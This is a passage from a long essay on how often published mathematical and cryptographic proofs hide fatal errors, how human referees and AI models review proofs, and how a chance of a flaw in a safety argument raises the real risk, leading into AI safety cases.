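| The repaired proof needs a stronger kind of hash function, with no practical example given | POEx | 1 |
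| New attacks showed that the claimed bound was false | LightMAC+, COBRA | 2 |
| The scheme was completely insecure | PAE, XLS | 2 |

So at least four of the ten errors were fatal to the result. That is close to the proportion in Lamport's count of serious errors, 11 in 28, but the agreement could easily be a coincidence. Nandi's group chose which proofs to examine, and even if the ten were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

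A proof can also be correct but cover a different scheme from the one people use, much like a misformalization. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell proved the security of a Bluetooth method for pairing two devices. Each device sends the other a point on a curve, and the owner checks that both screens show the same six-digit number. In Lindell's version, that number depends on both coordinates of each point, but real devices used only the x-coordinates. In 2018, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker could replace both y-coordinates with 0 without changing the number. A quarter of the time, the devices then agreed on a key that the attacker knew.

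### Are such flaws rare?

In 2007, Goldreich called such flaws rare but gave no count. He thought they made careful checking more important, because proofs are the only way to tell facts from conjectures. Bernstein replied that people can easily hear that a scheme has a proof without hearing that somebody later found an error in it, so even experts will tend to underestimate the number of known flaws. The total, including flaws nobody has found, may be much higher still.

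Koblitz and Menezes's survey doesn't show how common flawed security proofs are. Comparing its 45 entries with the 1,251 papers that cryptographers posted to their main preprint server in 2018 alone doesn't give a rate, because not all of those papers contain security proofs, and nobody has checked the ones that do closely enough to say how many are sound. Bernstein's plan to check 100 random papers may not provide the figure either, because he draws them from papers about attacks.

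Goldreich could be right about the rate, but the errors in OCB2 and XCB went unnoticed for a long time, so a low number of known flaws is less reassuring.

### Why a true result is less likely to save the proof

Experience with real maps supported the four-colour theorem even after Kempe's proof failed, but a new cryptographic scheme has no such history. Its designer has chosen one of many possible designs, and similar designs can differ completely in security. For example, the repaired version of OCB2 differs from the broken original by only one XOR.

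Designers also tend to remove whatever the proof doesn't seem to need, which leaves little margin if the proof is wrong. Hugo Krawczyk designed HMQV, a method for agreeing on a secret key, as a variant of the older MQV. He left out a check on the other party's public key because his proof appeared to work without it. MQV's designers had added that check to stop a known attack. Krawczyk's proof was flawed, and some versions of HMQV were open to the same attack.

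Years of use without a successful attack are some evidence that a scheme is secure. But Koblitz and Menezes warn that a claimed proof may discourage people from looking for attacks. OCB2 is a good example, because the attack on it took 14 years to find even though it needs almost no computation.

An attacker can also choose the input. A few extra words corrected the false theorems in the *Annals* sample, but in cryptography an equally small omission can allow a forgery. One method for checking a batch of RSA signatures multiplies the signatures together, raises the product to a public power e, and compares the result with the product of the messages' hashes. Its proof relied on the unstated assumption that all the messages in the batch were different.

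Suppose e = 3, and an attacker wants to get an unsigned message with hash H accepted. They add three copies to the batch, each with 1 as its signature, and multiply one genuine signature by H. This multiplies both sides of the comparison by H³, so the batch passes.

The theorem is true if the messages are required to be different. But then every program that uses the method must enforce this requirement, and Bellare and two colleagues argued that such restrictions make these schemes easy to misuse.

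## Can reviewers tell a harmless gap from a fatal one?

Reviewers passed both of XCB's flawed security proofs, even though the second was meant to improve on the first. A reviewer can let an error through by missing a gap, or by noticing it and deciding that it doesn't matter. Misjudging a gap is easy because a harmless one and a fatal one can look the same.

Suppose a mathematician writes "taking the limit inside the integral" in a proof without justifying the step. As n grows, xⁿ shrinks to 0 for every x from 0 up to but not including 1. The area under its graph between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1), which also shrinks to 0, so the step gives the right answer. The function (n + 1)xⁿ also shrinks to 0 at every such x, but the area under its graph is always 1. The same step, in the same words, now gives 0 instead of the correct answer, 1.

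### What referees read closely

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) is a sociologist's study based on 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and 100 technical reports by referees. Interviewees said they spend eight to ten hours on an average paper, and many said they do not read it line by line. They look for the outline of the argument and then for the place where it has to overcome the known difficulty. One would open a 70-page paper at page 37 because they had thought about the problem before and knew the hard part had to be there.

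Referees also slow down when a result seems too strong for the methods behind it, or when the level of detail suddenly changes. They skip what seems plausible. One referee found the first part of a 34-page paper excellent and "simply believed the second part". Greiffenhagen also summarizes Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians. When refereeing, they compared results with what they already knew, and typically checked in detail only the ones that looked surprising or suspicious.

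This is a sensible way to spend ten hours, but it mostly tests whether the conclusion of a step is believable. Kempe's conclusion was believable and even true, although his proof was flawed. An expert's sense of where the difficulty lies also comes from earlier attempts at the problem, so it is least useful when an author makes a mistake somewhere new.

Editors don't agree on how much referees should check. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals in March 2009, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered the question about checking proofs, six wanted referees to check all of them in detail and five wanted them to check some. One of the six added that they were happy to find a referee who checked even some. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3% of referees do a good job of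 checking correctness. The estimate was 61.3% at top journals and 42.5% at mid-level ones. These are the opinions of 13 people, and nobody tested the referees. Still, editors read a lot of reports, and they had little reason to disparage their own journals.

When referees find a problem, it is far more often a step they cannot follow than an outright mistake, and they may not know whether the step is wrong or how much it matters. One referee wrote that "the proof has a gap" but did not know how serious it was. Another withdrew an objection in the second round, no longer sure why they had raised it. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper that both thought was wrong, without finding the mistake.

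Referees usually learn how serious a gap is by asking the author to fill it. Wiles answered most of Katz's questions easily, and the one he couldn't answer had looked no more serious than the others. Katz had even sat through Wiles's lecture course on the proof without noticing the problem. This method only works if somebody asks, so it misses gaps in steps that the referee found too plausible to question.

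### Do mathematicians agree on what is missing?

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. They disagreed substantially, even though the mathematics was far below the level of their own research. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

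The researchers then showed the people who had accepted the proof a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most still accepted the proof. They seem to have understood the objection and considered the gap harmless, while their colleagues considered it disqualifying. If they had only overlooked the gap, pointing it out should have changed their minds. A second reader would not settle such a case, because the two readers would apply different standards.

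A single argument is limited evidence, and this one may have been unusually contentious. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments to judge. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. They agreed strongly about typical proofs that used standard methods. However, Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of mathematicians and students and found apparent disagreement about even short proofs.

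Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Cryptographers agreed for 14 years that OCB2's flawed proof was sound. These experiments measure whether mathematicians share a standard, but they don't measure how often the shared verdict is wrong.

### Trusted authors and familiar arguments

Referees of mathematics papers usually know who the author is, and they take it into account. One editor told Geist and colleagues that some papers need hardly any checking, such as those by famous mathematicians, who are responsible for getting their own work right. But Greiffenhagen's interviewees trusted authors only in areas where those authors had a record, and they distrusted authors known for sloppy papers. In the interviews for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments, supposedly by either fellow mathematicians or undergraduates.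 Their evaluations of identical arguments depended on the supposed author.

An author's record is evidence about whether a gap is harmless. A careful mathematician who writes "it is easy to see" has probably worked out the missing step. But this evidence can fail. One of Greiffenhagen's editors described a case in which a very good mathematician writes a difficult, technical paper whose conclusion everybody expects to be true, but the proof is subtly wrong.

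Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, was in that position twice, and he described both cases in a 2014 essay on why he turned to computer-checked proofs. In the early 1990s he wrote a paper that became part of the foundation of motivic cohomology, a theory that connects algebra with the study of shapes. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work. He discovered a mistake in the proof of a key lemma only when he lectured on the paper in 1999 and 2000, with Pierre Deligne taking notes and checking every step. The lemma could not be saved as stated, but the theory survived because a weaker and more complicated version was enough for all the applications.

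Voevodsky put the other readers' oversight down to more than bad luck, because he thought people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

The second case went worse. Around 1990, Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about ∞-groupoids, algebraic objects meant to capture the essential shape of a space. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the theorem had a counterexample, but he could not say which step of their proof was wrong, so a reader could not easily tell which side had made the mistake. The gap was fatal to the result, yet Voevodsky, one of the people best placed to find it, remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after the counterexample appeared. By his account, other mathematicians stopped using the result, but nobody challenged him or Kapranov, who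 both had strong reputations.

### What AI reviewers miss

AI models don't get tired after ten hours, and people can test them on thousands of proofs with known errors. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Mathematicians with PhD-level training marked the first fatal error in each proof and any recoverable errors before it. They read past the first error because it is often not the fatal one.

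One of the proofs was meant to show that, among all curves enclosing a given area, the circle is the shortest. The experts found two errors in it. In one step, the model defined an arrow pointing to the right of the curve and then applied the formula for an arrow pointing left. They called this recoverable. At the end, the model showed that any shortest curve must be a circle and concluded that the circle is the shortest, without showing that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would make 1 the largest whole number, because every whole number above 1 has a larger square and so can't be the largest.

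The experts called this error fatal. But Jakob Steiner left the same gap in his nineteenth-century proofs of this theorem, and later mathematicians closed it by proving that a shortest curve exists. The gap is arguably repairable by the definitions used for Kempe and Wiles. Kong and colleagues use "fatal" more broadly, for any error that breaks the argument as written, even if a known theorem would fix it. They do not report how many of the errors were fatal and how many were recoverable.

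The models had to decide whether each proof was correct. The last two columns of the table follow from their scores. For example, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and 26.7% of the flawed ones, so its acceptance roughly triples the odds that a proof is valid.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Acceptance multiplies the odds of "valid" by | Rejection multiplies the odds of "flawed" by |
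|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 1.6 | 10.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the flawed proofs, so its approval was weak evidence that a proof was correct. It rarely objected, but it was usually right when it did. GPT-5.5 caught far more errors but also raised many more false alarms.

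A model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, so Kong and colleagues also scored the explanations. A model got full marks for finding every relevant error, three-quarters for finding the first fatal error but missing smaller ones, and half for rejecting a flawed proof mostly on other grounds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest on flawed proofs, with 55.8%. Given this scoring, it must have found the main error in between 41% and 71% of them.

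These scores still don't show whether a model can tell a harmless gap from a fatal one. A proof with only a recoverable error counted as flawed, and a model that found a fatal error did not have to call it fatal. GPT-5.5's mistakes are more revealing. It wrongly accepted 112 flawed proofs, and in 51 of them the error it missed was an unjustified leap. Kong and colleagues define this as asserting a nontrivial claim without adequate proof, often with words such as "clearly" or "it follows". GPT-5.5 also wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict and objected to conventional omissions, equivalent wording or unimportant choices of notation.

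The model accepted leaps that needed an argument and objected to omissions that didn't need one, so making it stricter would reduce the first kind of mistake but increase the second. The weaker model Intern-S2-Preview-35B wrongly rejected only 17 valid proofs, but it accepted 251 flawed ones, 100 of which contained an unjustified leap that it had missed.

Skill at writing proofs only partly carried over to reviewing them. On 31 problems where the team could compare the two skills, better provers were also better at rejecting flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But the correlation with overall reviewing performance was only 0.21, partly because GPT-5.5, the best prover, rejected so many valid proofs.

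The results in the table may not apply to AI review in general. The team deliberately kept proofs that an AI checker was unsure about, so ordinary proofs should be easier to judge. The models are also older than GPT-6.1 Sol, which MathArena used to search papers for counterexamples.

### When the author is an AI

Human authors tend to be brief where the argument is familiar and careful where it is new, and referees rely on this when they decide what to skip. Boldt (2026), in *EXPLANATIONS, PROMPTS, AND FORMALIZATIONS*, warns that language models often do the reverse, explaining routine steps in exhausting detail and glossing over new ones. Several referees noticed this in First Proof, a project in which experts judged AI solutions to research-level problems without knowing which system had written them. Boldt suggests that routine steps appear many times in a model's training data, whereas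 new ones do not.

If he is right, a short, confident sentence in an AI-written proof may mark the step that most needs checking. The proof's style also stops being evidence of care. Boldt points out that models learn to produce text that looks like a proof, and he says their proofs commonly contain subtle mistakes, "some small and some fatal".

OpenAI's recent releases contain both harmless and fatal gaps. In October 2026 the company released hundreds of mathematical results, and within a day three of the manuscripts had failed because of a sign error. A wrong sign is the standard example of a harmless slip, like the left-right mix-up in the proof about the circle. A lemma in OpenAI's August 2026 collection had one of its conditions reversed, which sounds much worse, but a local repair was enough. The size of a mistake on the page is a poor guide to the damage, which depends, as with borrowed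 lemmas, on how much of the later argument relies on the wrong statement.

### Judging proposals instead of proofs

Mathematicians can try to settle a dispute about a gap by filling it or finding a counterexample, but people who review AI safety plans often can't do either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge such plans by asking them which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

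Someone flipping a coin for each of the 92 pairs would score 60% or more about one time in 25, and this was the best score among several models, so it is only weak evidence that any of them did more than guess. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, they scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

A model could be bad at choosing the better of two proposals and still be good at finding a fatal gap in one of them. The human figure matters more here, because if experts match the labels only about three-quarters of the time, part of the difficulty lies in the question itself, and the labels are a much less certain standard than a Lean proof or a counterexample.

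### How much does "this looks routine" tell a reviewer?

A step usually looks routine because it resembles steps that have worked before, and that resemblance is evidence that it works too. But reviewers read routine-looking steps less closely, so they are more likely to miss errors in them.

Suppose a paper has 5 key steps and 45 routine ones. Before review, each key step has a 4% chance of being wrong and each routine step a 0.5% chance. The referee catches 80% of the errors in key steps but only 10% of those in routine steps. After review, the chance of an error is 0.8% for each key step and 0.45% for each routine one, so a key step is less than twice as likely to be wrong as a routine step, down from eight times as likely. Because there are so many routine steps, they now contain about five-sixths of the remaining errors.

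The real numbers will vary by paper, but the effect occurs whenever reviewers concentrate on the steps that look hard. A reader of a published proof should therefore be less reassured by a routine-looking step than the author was.

We can roughly estimate how much a reviewer's approval of a whole proof lowers the chance that it contains a serious error. Suppose a third of the papers in a field contain one, the rate Lamport found in the papers Bergman reviewed. If the models performed as they did on the benchmark, acceptance by GPT-5.5 would lower the chance from 33% to about 14%, and acceptance by Claude Opus 4.8 would lower it to about 24%.

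No comparable measurement exists for human referees, but the editors' estimate that 52% of referees do a good job allows a crude comparison. Suppose, generously, that those referees catch every serious error, the others catch none, and nobody rejects a sound paper. Approval would then roughly double the odds that a paper is sound, which would put human referees between Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the table.

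Several approvals are stronger evidence than one, provided the reviewers don't all skip the same steps. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that each additional expert who finds no error makes a substantial error less likely, because experts with different backgrounds check proofs in different ways. Repeated checks by one AI model don't have this advantage. Kong and colleagues trained a model to check proofs, and it rejected 77% of the flawed ones in a single pass. They then ran it eight times and accepted a proof only if all eight passes did. Almost no flawed proofs would have got through if the passes had been independent, but 15% did, because the model mostly overlooked the same errors each time.

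## How likely is a routine step to hide a fatal error?

A reviewer's approval makes it less likely that a proof is wrong, but the remaining risk depends on how common errors were before review. Nobody has measured how often a routine step hides a fatal error. We can estimate it roughly from the counts by Lamport, MathArena and Axiom, as long as we don't confuse the share of known gaps that are fatal with the chance that a given step contains a fatal gap, which is far smaller.

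### The fatal share

Of the 28 serious errors that Lamport counted in Bergman's reviews, 11 (39%) were fatal to the result. With so few cases, the true share could be quite different. Suppose we initially considered every share f from 0% to 100% equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, we should then weight each share by the chance of finding 11 fatal errors among 28, which is proportional to f¹¹(1 − f)¹⁷. The weighted average is (11 + 1)/(28 + 2), or 40%, and there is a 95% chance that f lies between about 24% and 58%.

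This estimate treats the errors as independent, but two of the false results Lamport counted rested on errors in other papers in the sample. Without those two, 9 of the 26 errors are fatal, and the estimate falls to 36%. Nandi's group found ten errors in security proofs, at least four of them fatal to the result, and the same method gives 42% for these.

The share of errors fatal to the *proof* could be anything from 39% to 100%, because nobody knows how many of the other 17 were repairable.

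For a gap that looks minor, 40% is probably much too high. Lamport left out mistakes that looked easy to correct, and most minor-looking gaps are presumably of that kind. To illustrate with an invented ratio, if Bergman's reviews had also reported four easily corrected mistakes for every serious one, the same 11 fatal errors would have been 11 out of 140 mistakes, or 8%.

MathArena included slight defects. Its model found a counterexample in 422 earlier papers, and 39 of them (9%, with a margin of roughly 7% to 12%) had a major counterexample. Excluding the edge cases raises the share to 16%.

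The result is similar for machine-learning papers. 程 (2026) reports in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* that the GPT-5 checker built by Bianchi and colleagues flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, 54% of them in mathematics or formulas. About 24% of the ICLR papers and 31% of the NeurIPS papers, from two leading conferences, had a potentially substantive flag. If each of those papers had only one such flag, roughly 5% to 7% of all flags were potentially substantive. The share is higher if some papers had several.

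About 40% of errors that a careful reader has judged serious are fatal to the result, compared with roughly 10% of all errors.

### Thirty-four deviations from one proof

The classification of finite simple groups seems to suggest an even lower share, since none of the 34 noteworthy deviations that Axiom reported was fatal to the final theorem. If each deviation independently had a chance f of being fatal, the chance that none would be fatal is (1 − f)³⁴. This drops to 5% when f is about 8.4%, so we could rule out a higher f with 95% confidence.

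But the deviations were not independent. They all concern the proof of one theorem, and if that theorem is true, none of them can be fatal to it. Axiom established that one theorem is true, which is much less informative than 34 separate successes. If the deviations count as ten independent cases, the upper bound rises to 26%. If they count as one, it rises to 95%, which is too high to be useful.

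Lamport also asked whether a paper's own result was false, which is a different question. Axiom's agents found a false lemma in the work on quasithin groups, and Cook describes the Unbalanced Group Theorem as true but its proof as flawed. The share of deviations that are fatal to a single lemma or paper's proof is therefore above zero, and the 9% bound does not apply to it.

### The rate per step

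Suppose that each paper Bergman reviewed had 100 routine steps, that all the serious errors were in those steps, and that each step had the same independent chance r of containing one. The probability that a paper has no serious errors is then (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. Two-thirds of the papers had none, so r = 1 − (2/3)^(1/100), or about 0.40%. For errors fatal to the result, the same calculation uses the 13% of papers that contained a false result and gives 0.14% per step.

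The figure of 100 is only a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Routine steps per paper | Chance of a serious error, per step | Chance of an error fatal to the result, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.70% |
| 100 | 0.40% | 0.14% |
| 500 | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.01% |

What counts as one step is partly a matter of taste. Someone who divides proofs finely will get a lower error rate per step but will also count more steps in the next argument, and the two effects cancel. It is therefore safer to use a typical paper as the unit of length. An argument twice as long as the papers Bergman read has a 1 − (2/3)² = 56% chance of containing a serious error, however we count the steps.

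Other evidence mostly gives lower rates. MathArena found major errors in 6% of papers, or 0.06% per step if each paper has 100 steps. The original classification proof has more than 500 articles, so at 100 steps each, Axiom's 34 deviations are about 0.07% of the steps. Cureton and colleagues report that the formal proof has 2.05 million declarations (separately named definitions and results), which is one deviation for every 60,000. But AI agents wrote many of these as small intermediate results that a referee would not count as separate steps.

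Mathematicians' guesses cover a wider range. Gwern's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* repeats a remark by Ralph Boas, a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that most new results are true but perhaps half the proofs are plainly wrong. A mathematician friend of Anders Sandberg thought that 1% or fewer of papers were seriously flawed. At 100 steps per paper, these guesses correspond to error rates of 0.7% and at most 0.01% per step. Both guesses are second-hand, and neither is known to be based on a count.

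### How the risk grows in a long argument

If each of n steps fails independently with probability r, all of them are sound with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Steps | r = 0.01% | r = 0.14% | r = 0.40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 4% |
| 100 | 1% | 13% | 33% |
| 500 | 5% | 50% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 75% | 98% |

For short arguments, the risk is close to n times r. The risk levels off as n grows, because an argument that has already failed can't fail again. To keep the chance of an error below 1% in an argument of 100 steps, r must be below about 0.01%, a fortieth of the rate derived from Lamport's count.

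The formula applies only to arguments that need every step. An error in a side remark doesn't affect the conclusion, and if two separate arguments reach the same conclusion, only one has to be sound. This is one reason the classification survived despite the length of its proof.

The assumption that errors are independent is a bigger problem, because errors often share a cause. An author may misremember a definition and use it in 20 places, or a whole field may rely on the same false lemma. In the extreme case, either every step fails or none does, so an argument of any length fails with probability r. At a rate of 0.40%, the risk that a 100-step argument fails could be anywhere from 0.4% to 40%, depending on how the errors are related. Independent errors give 33%, which is near the top of that range.

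However, long arguments can still be risky when errors share causes. The 0.40% rate also depends on assuming independence, so it changes when we drop that assumption. Suppose that half of all papers come from careful authors who make a serious error in 0.05% of steps, and half from careless authors who make one in 1% of steps. About 34% of papers with 100 steps will then contain a serious error, which is close to what Lamport found. For papers with 1,000 steps, the risk is 70% instead of the 98% implied by independence, because careful authors' long arguments are often sound. A reviewer who knows which kind of author wrote a paper should use that author's rate.

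A count of failures is also less informative when the failures share a cause. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the 722 manuscripts covered 372 problems, so many of them were related. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but the same sign error was behind all three, so they may be a single failure that spread. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the three were among the roughly 55% of manuscripts that came without Lean code. One day was also far too short for anyone to read the other manuscripts.

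### Biases in the record

All these counts include only errors that somebody found, so they understate the rate per step. The AI checker that Bianchi and colleagues tested missed 40% of the mistakes they had planted. Nobody knows how many serious errors Bergman missed, but if he missed the same share, about 49% of the papers contained one, and the rate per step rises from 0.40% to 0.67%.

The fatal share is probably biased the other way, with recorded errors being fatal to the result more often than errors in general. People can discover a false theorem by applying it and reaching a contradiction, but this can't expose a broken proof of a true theorem. A search for counterexamples, like MathArena's, also misses such proofs.

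Quiet repairs add to this bias. Castillo-Ramirez notes that experts never write down many of the mistakes they know about, and those are probably mostly the ones they know how to fix. Gwern's essay quotes a story by the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota about David Hilbert's collected papers. The publishers found so many errors, some serious, that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them, which took three years. She corrected all but one paper, a late attempt to prove the continuum hypothesis, without major changes to any theorem. This is only an anecdote about an exceptional mathematician, but if it is accurate, very few of the errors in those papers were fatal.

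Readers find more gaps in a famous proof, but they also try harder to repair them. Collections of notable errors overrepresent fatal ones, while theorems that people choose to formalize have usually survived decades of use. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, audited Anthropic's AI-generated Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One AI agent compared selected parts of the published papers with the Lean version, and a second agent challenged its report. None of the differences they investigated established an error in the literature. But the Lean proof replaces some general results with special cases sufficient for Fermat's theorem, so a mistake in a general version might not affect it. The published proof has also had 30 years of attention from number theorists, which an obscure paper hasn't.

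Google DeepMind's collection is biased towards recent work, and 新智元 reports that its folders for earlier centuries are still mostly empty. Mathematicians have had little time to find or repair errors in new papers, so older results that many people have used are probably more reliable.

The most serious limitation is that no dataset records how a gap looked before anyone examined it. MathArena's team sorted errors by severity only after it had the counterexamples, and Lamport classified errors that Bergman had already explained. A reviewer who accepts a step without checking it has neither a counterexample nor an explanation of the error.

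The chance that a minor-looking gap is fatal depends on how often fatal gaps look minor. Suppose that 9% of gaps are fatal to the result, as in MathArena's data, and that 90% of the harmless ones look minor. If 90% of fatal gaps also look minor, a minor-looking gap is still fatal 9% of the time. If half of them do, the chance is 5%, and if only a tenth do, it is 1%. A few percent is a reasonable guess, but measuring it would require reviewers to rate how serious each gap looks before anyone tries to fill it.

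### When an argument for safety may be flawed

Error rates matter most when someone relies on an argument to show that a disaster is extremely unlikely. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a model that gives the incumbent a chance of more than 999,999,999 in a billion of winning an election. Someone who knows nothing else about the election should be much less confident, because the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than one in a billion.

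Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X mean that the disaster happens, and A that the argument against it is sound. Either the disaster happens and the argument is sound, or the disaster happens and the argument is flawed. These cases can't overlap, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

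P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X | A). No argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed. The total risk is then 0.99 in a million, from the case where the argument is sound, plus 1% of the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed.

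| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 in a million |

If the risk given a flawed argument is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 100 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If a more precise calculation cut the analysts' estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, the overall risk would fall by only about 1%. Checking the argument would help far more, because halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve the overall risk.

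The correction is large only when the claimed risk is very small. If the reported risk had been 10%, a 1% chance of a flaw would make little difference. Errors could also have made the estimate too high, but the true risk can be much further above a near-zero estimate than below it.

### How likely is a flaw in a risk assessment?

A 1% chance of a flaw is low compared with Lamport's count, in which 13% of papers contained a false result and 33% a serious error. Ord and colleagues suggested 0.1% for an argument that looks very solid. They cited an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treated this as a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, because many are never retracted. They also cited a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results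 contained mistakes, mostly from rounding or copying.

An argument about the physical world can fail even if its mathematics is correct. Ord and colleagues say a sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model of the situation and correct calculations. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Checking their calculations with a proof assistant would not have revealed the omission. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

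The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is a particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Some people worried that it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, which is more than a million times the estimated risk. At 0.40% per step, that chance would be 11%.

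The collider's safety assessment did have a gap. Physicists had argued that if such collisions were dangerous, cosmic rays would already have destroyed planets and stars. But nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. They repaired the gap with an argument that relies on a complex model of how planets form. Their upper bound on the risk, one in a trillion per year, was lower than the previous one.

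### Can anyone know the risk if the argument fails?

The formula requires P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Critics can object that nobody knows this probability, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. They call it the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

Anyone who uses the reported one in a million as the overall risk is still estimating the risk if the argument is wrong. They are assuming that it is also one in a million, which is usually implausible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. If such an argument had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the overall risk could be that low only if the probability of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁶.

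Often we only need to work out how small the unknown probability would have to be. Because neither term of the formula can be negative, P(X) is at least P(X | not A) × P(not A). Ord and colleagues applied this to the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the product would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and the people defending the experiment would need a reason to believe that it was that low.

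This bound is useful, but it can make almost anything look unacceptable. If "we don't know" always counts as more than 0.15%, no safety argument for an experiment with such high stakes will be good enough. It is fairer to ask what we would believe without the argument. Nobody has any reason to think that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so a mistake in a proof that pencils are safe would hardly raise our estimate of the risk. If Kempe's proof had been the only evidence for the four-colour theorem, its flaw would have been a reason to worry, but people had already coloured many maps with four colours. When a safety argument is flawed, the risk is still low if there is good independent evidence of safety, but it can be high if the argument was the main reason to believe that something is safe.

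Another reply is that people have to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It argues that risk managers often have only imprecise, contested probabilities based on expert judgment, and must use them when doing nothing is one of the options. This is a good reason to use a rough estimate, but not to trust it. In the table, the plausible values of P(X | not A) run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, which changes the overall risk by a factor of about 500. A decision that depends on where in that range the true value lies needs more evidence.

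A second argument can supply some of it. The chance of a flaw never reaches zero, but if two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, both fail only 0.01% of the time. With a 1 in 100 risk when both fail, the overall risk falls from 101 in a million to about 2 in a million. The black-hole analysis by Steven Giddings and Mangano works roughly like this:

1. Several physical theories imply that any black holes the collider made would evaporate almost at once.
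2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced similar black holes that the Earth would have stopped, and the Earth is still here.
3. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

A backup argument is much less valuable when its flaws have the same cause as the first argument's. If the second argument fails in 20% of the cases where the first does, both fail 0.2% of the time, and the overall risk is about 21 in a million instead of 2. The second security proof for XCB offered even less protection because it repeated the first proof's mistake.

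## Do the same odds apply to AI safety cases?

The collider's defenders made several arguments, so that a later one could hold if an earlier one failed. AI developers increasingly defend their models in a similar way. They can't prove that a model is safe like a theorem, so their safety cases combine a little logic with a lot of evidence from tests. We can't assume that such arguments fail as rarely as proofs do, or that people can repair them as often.

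### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

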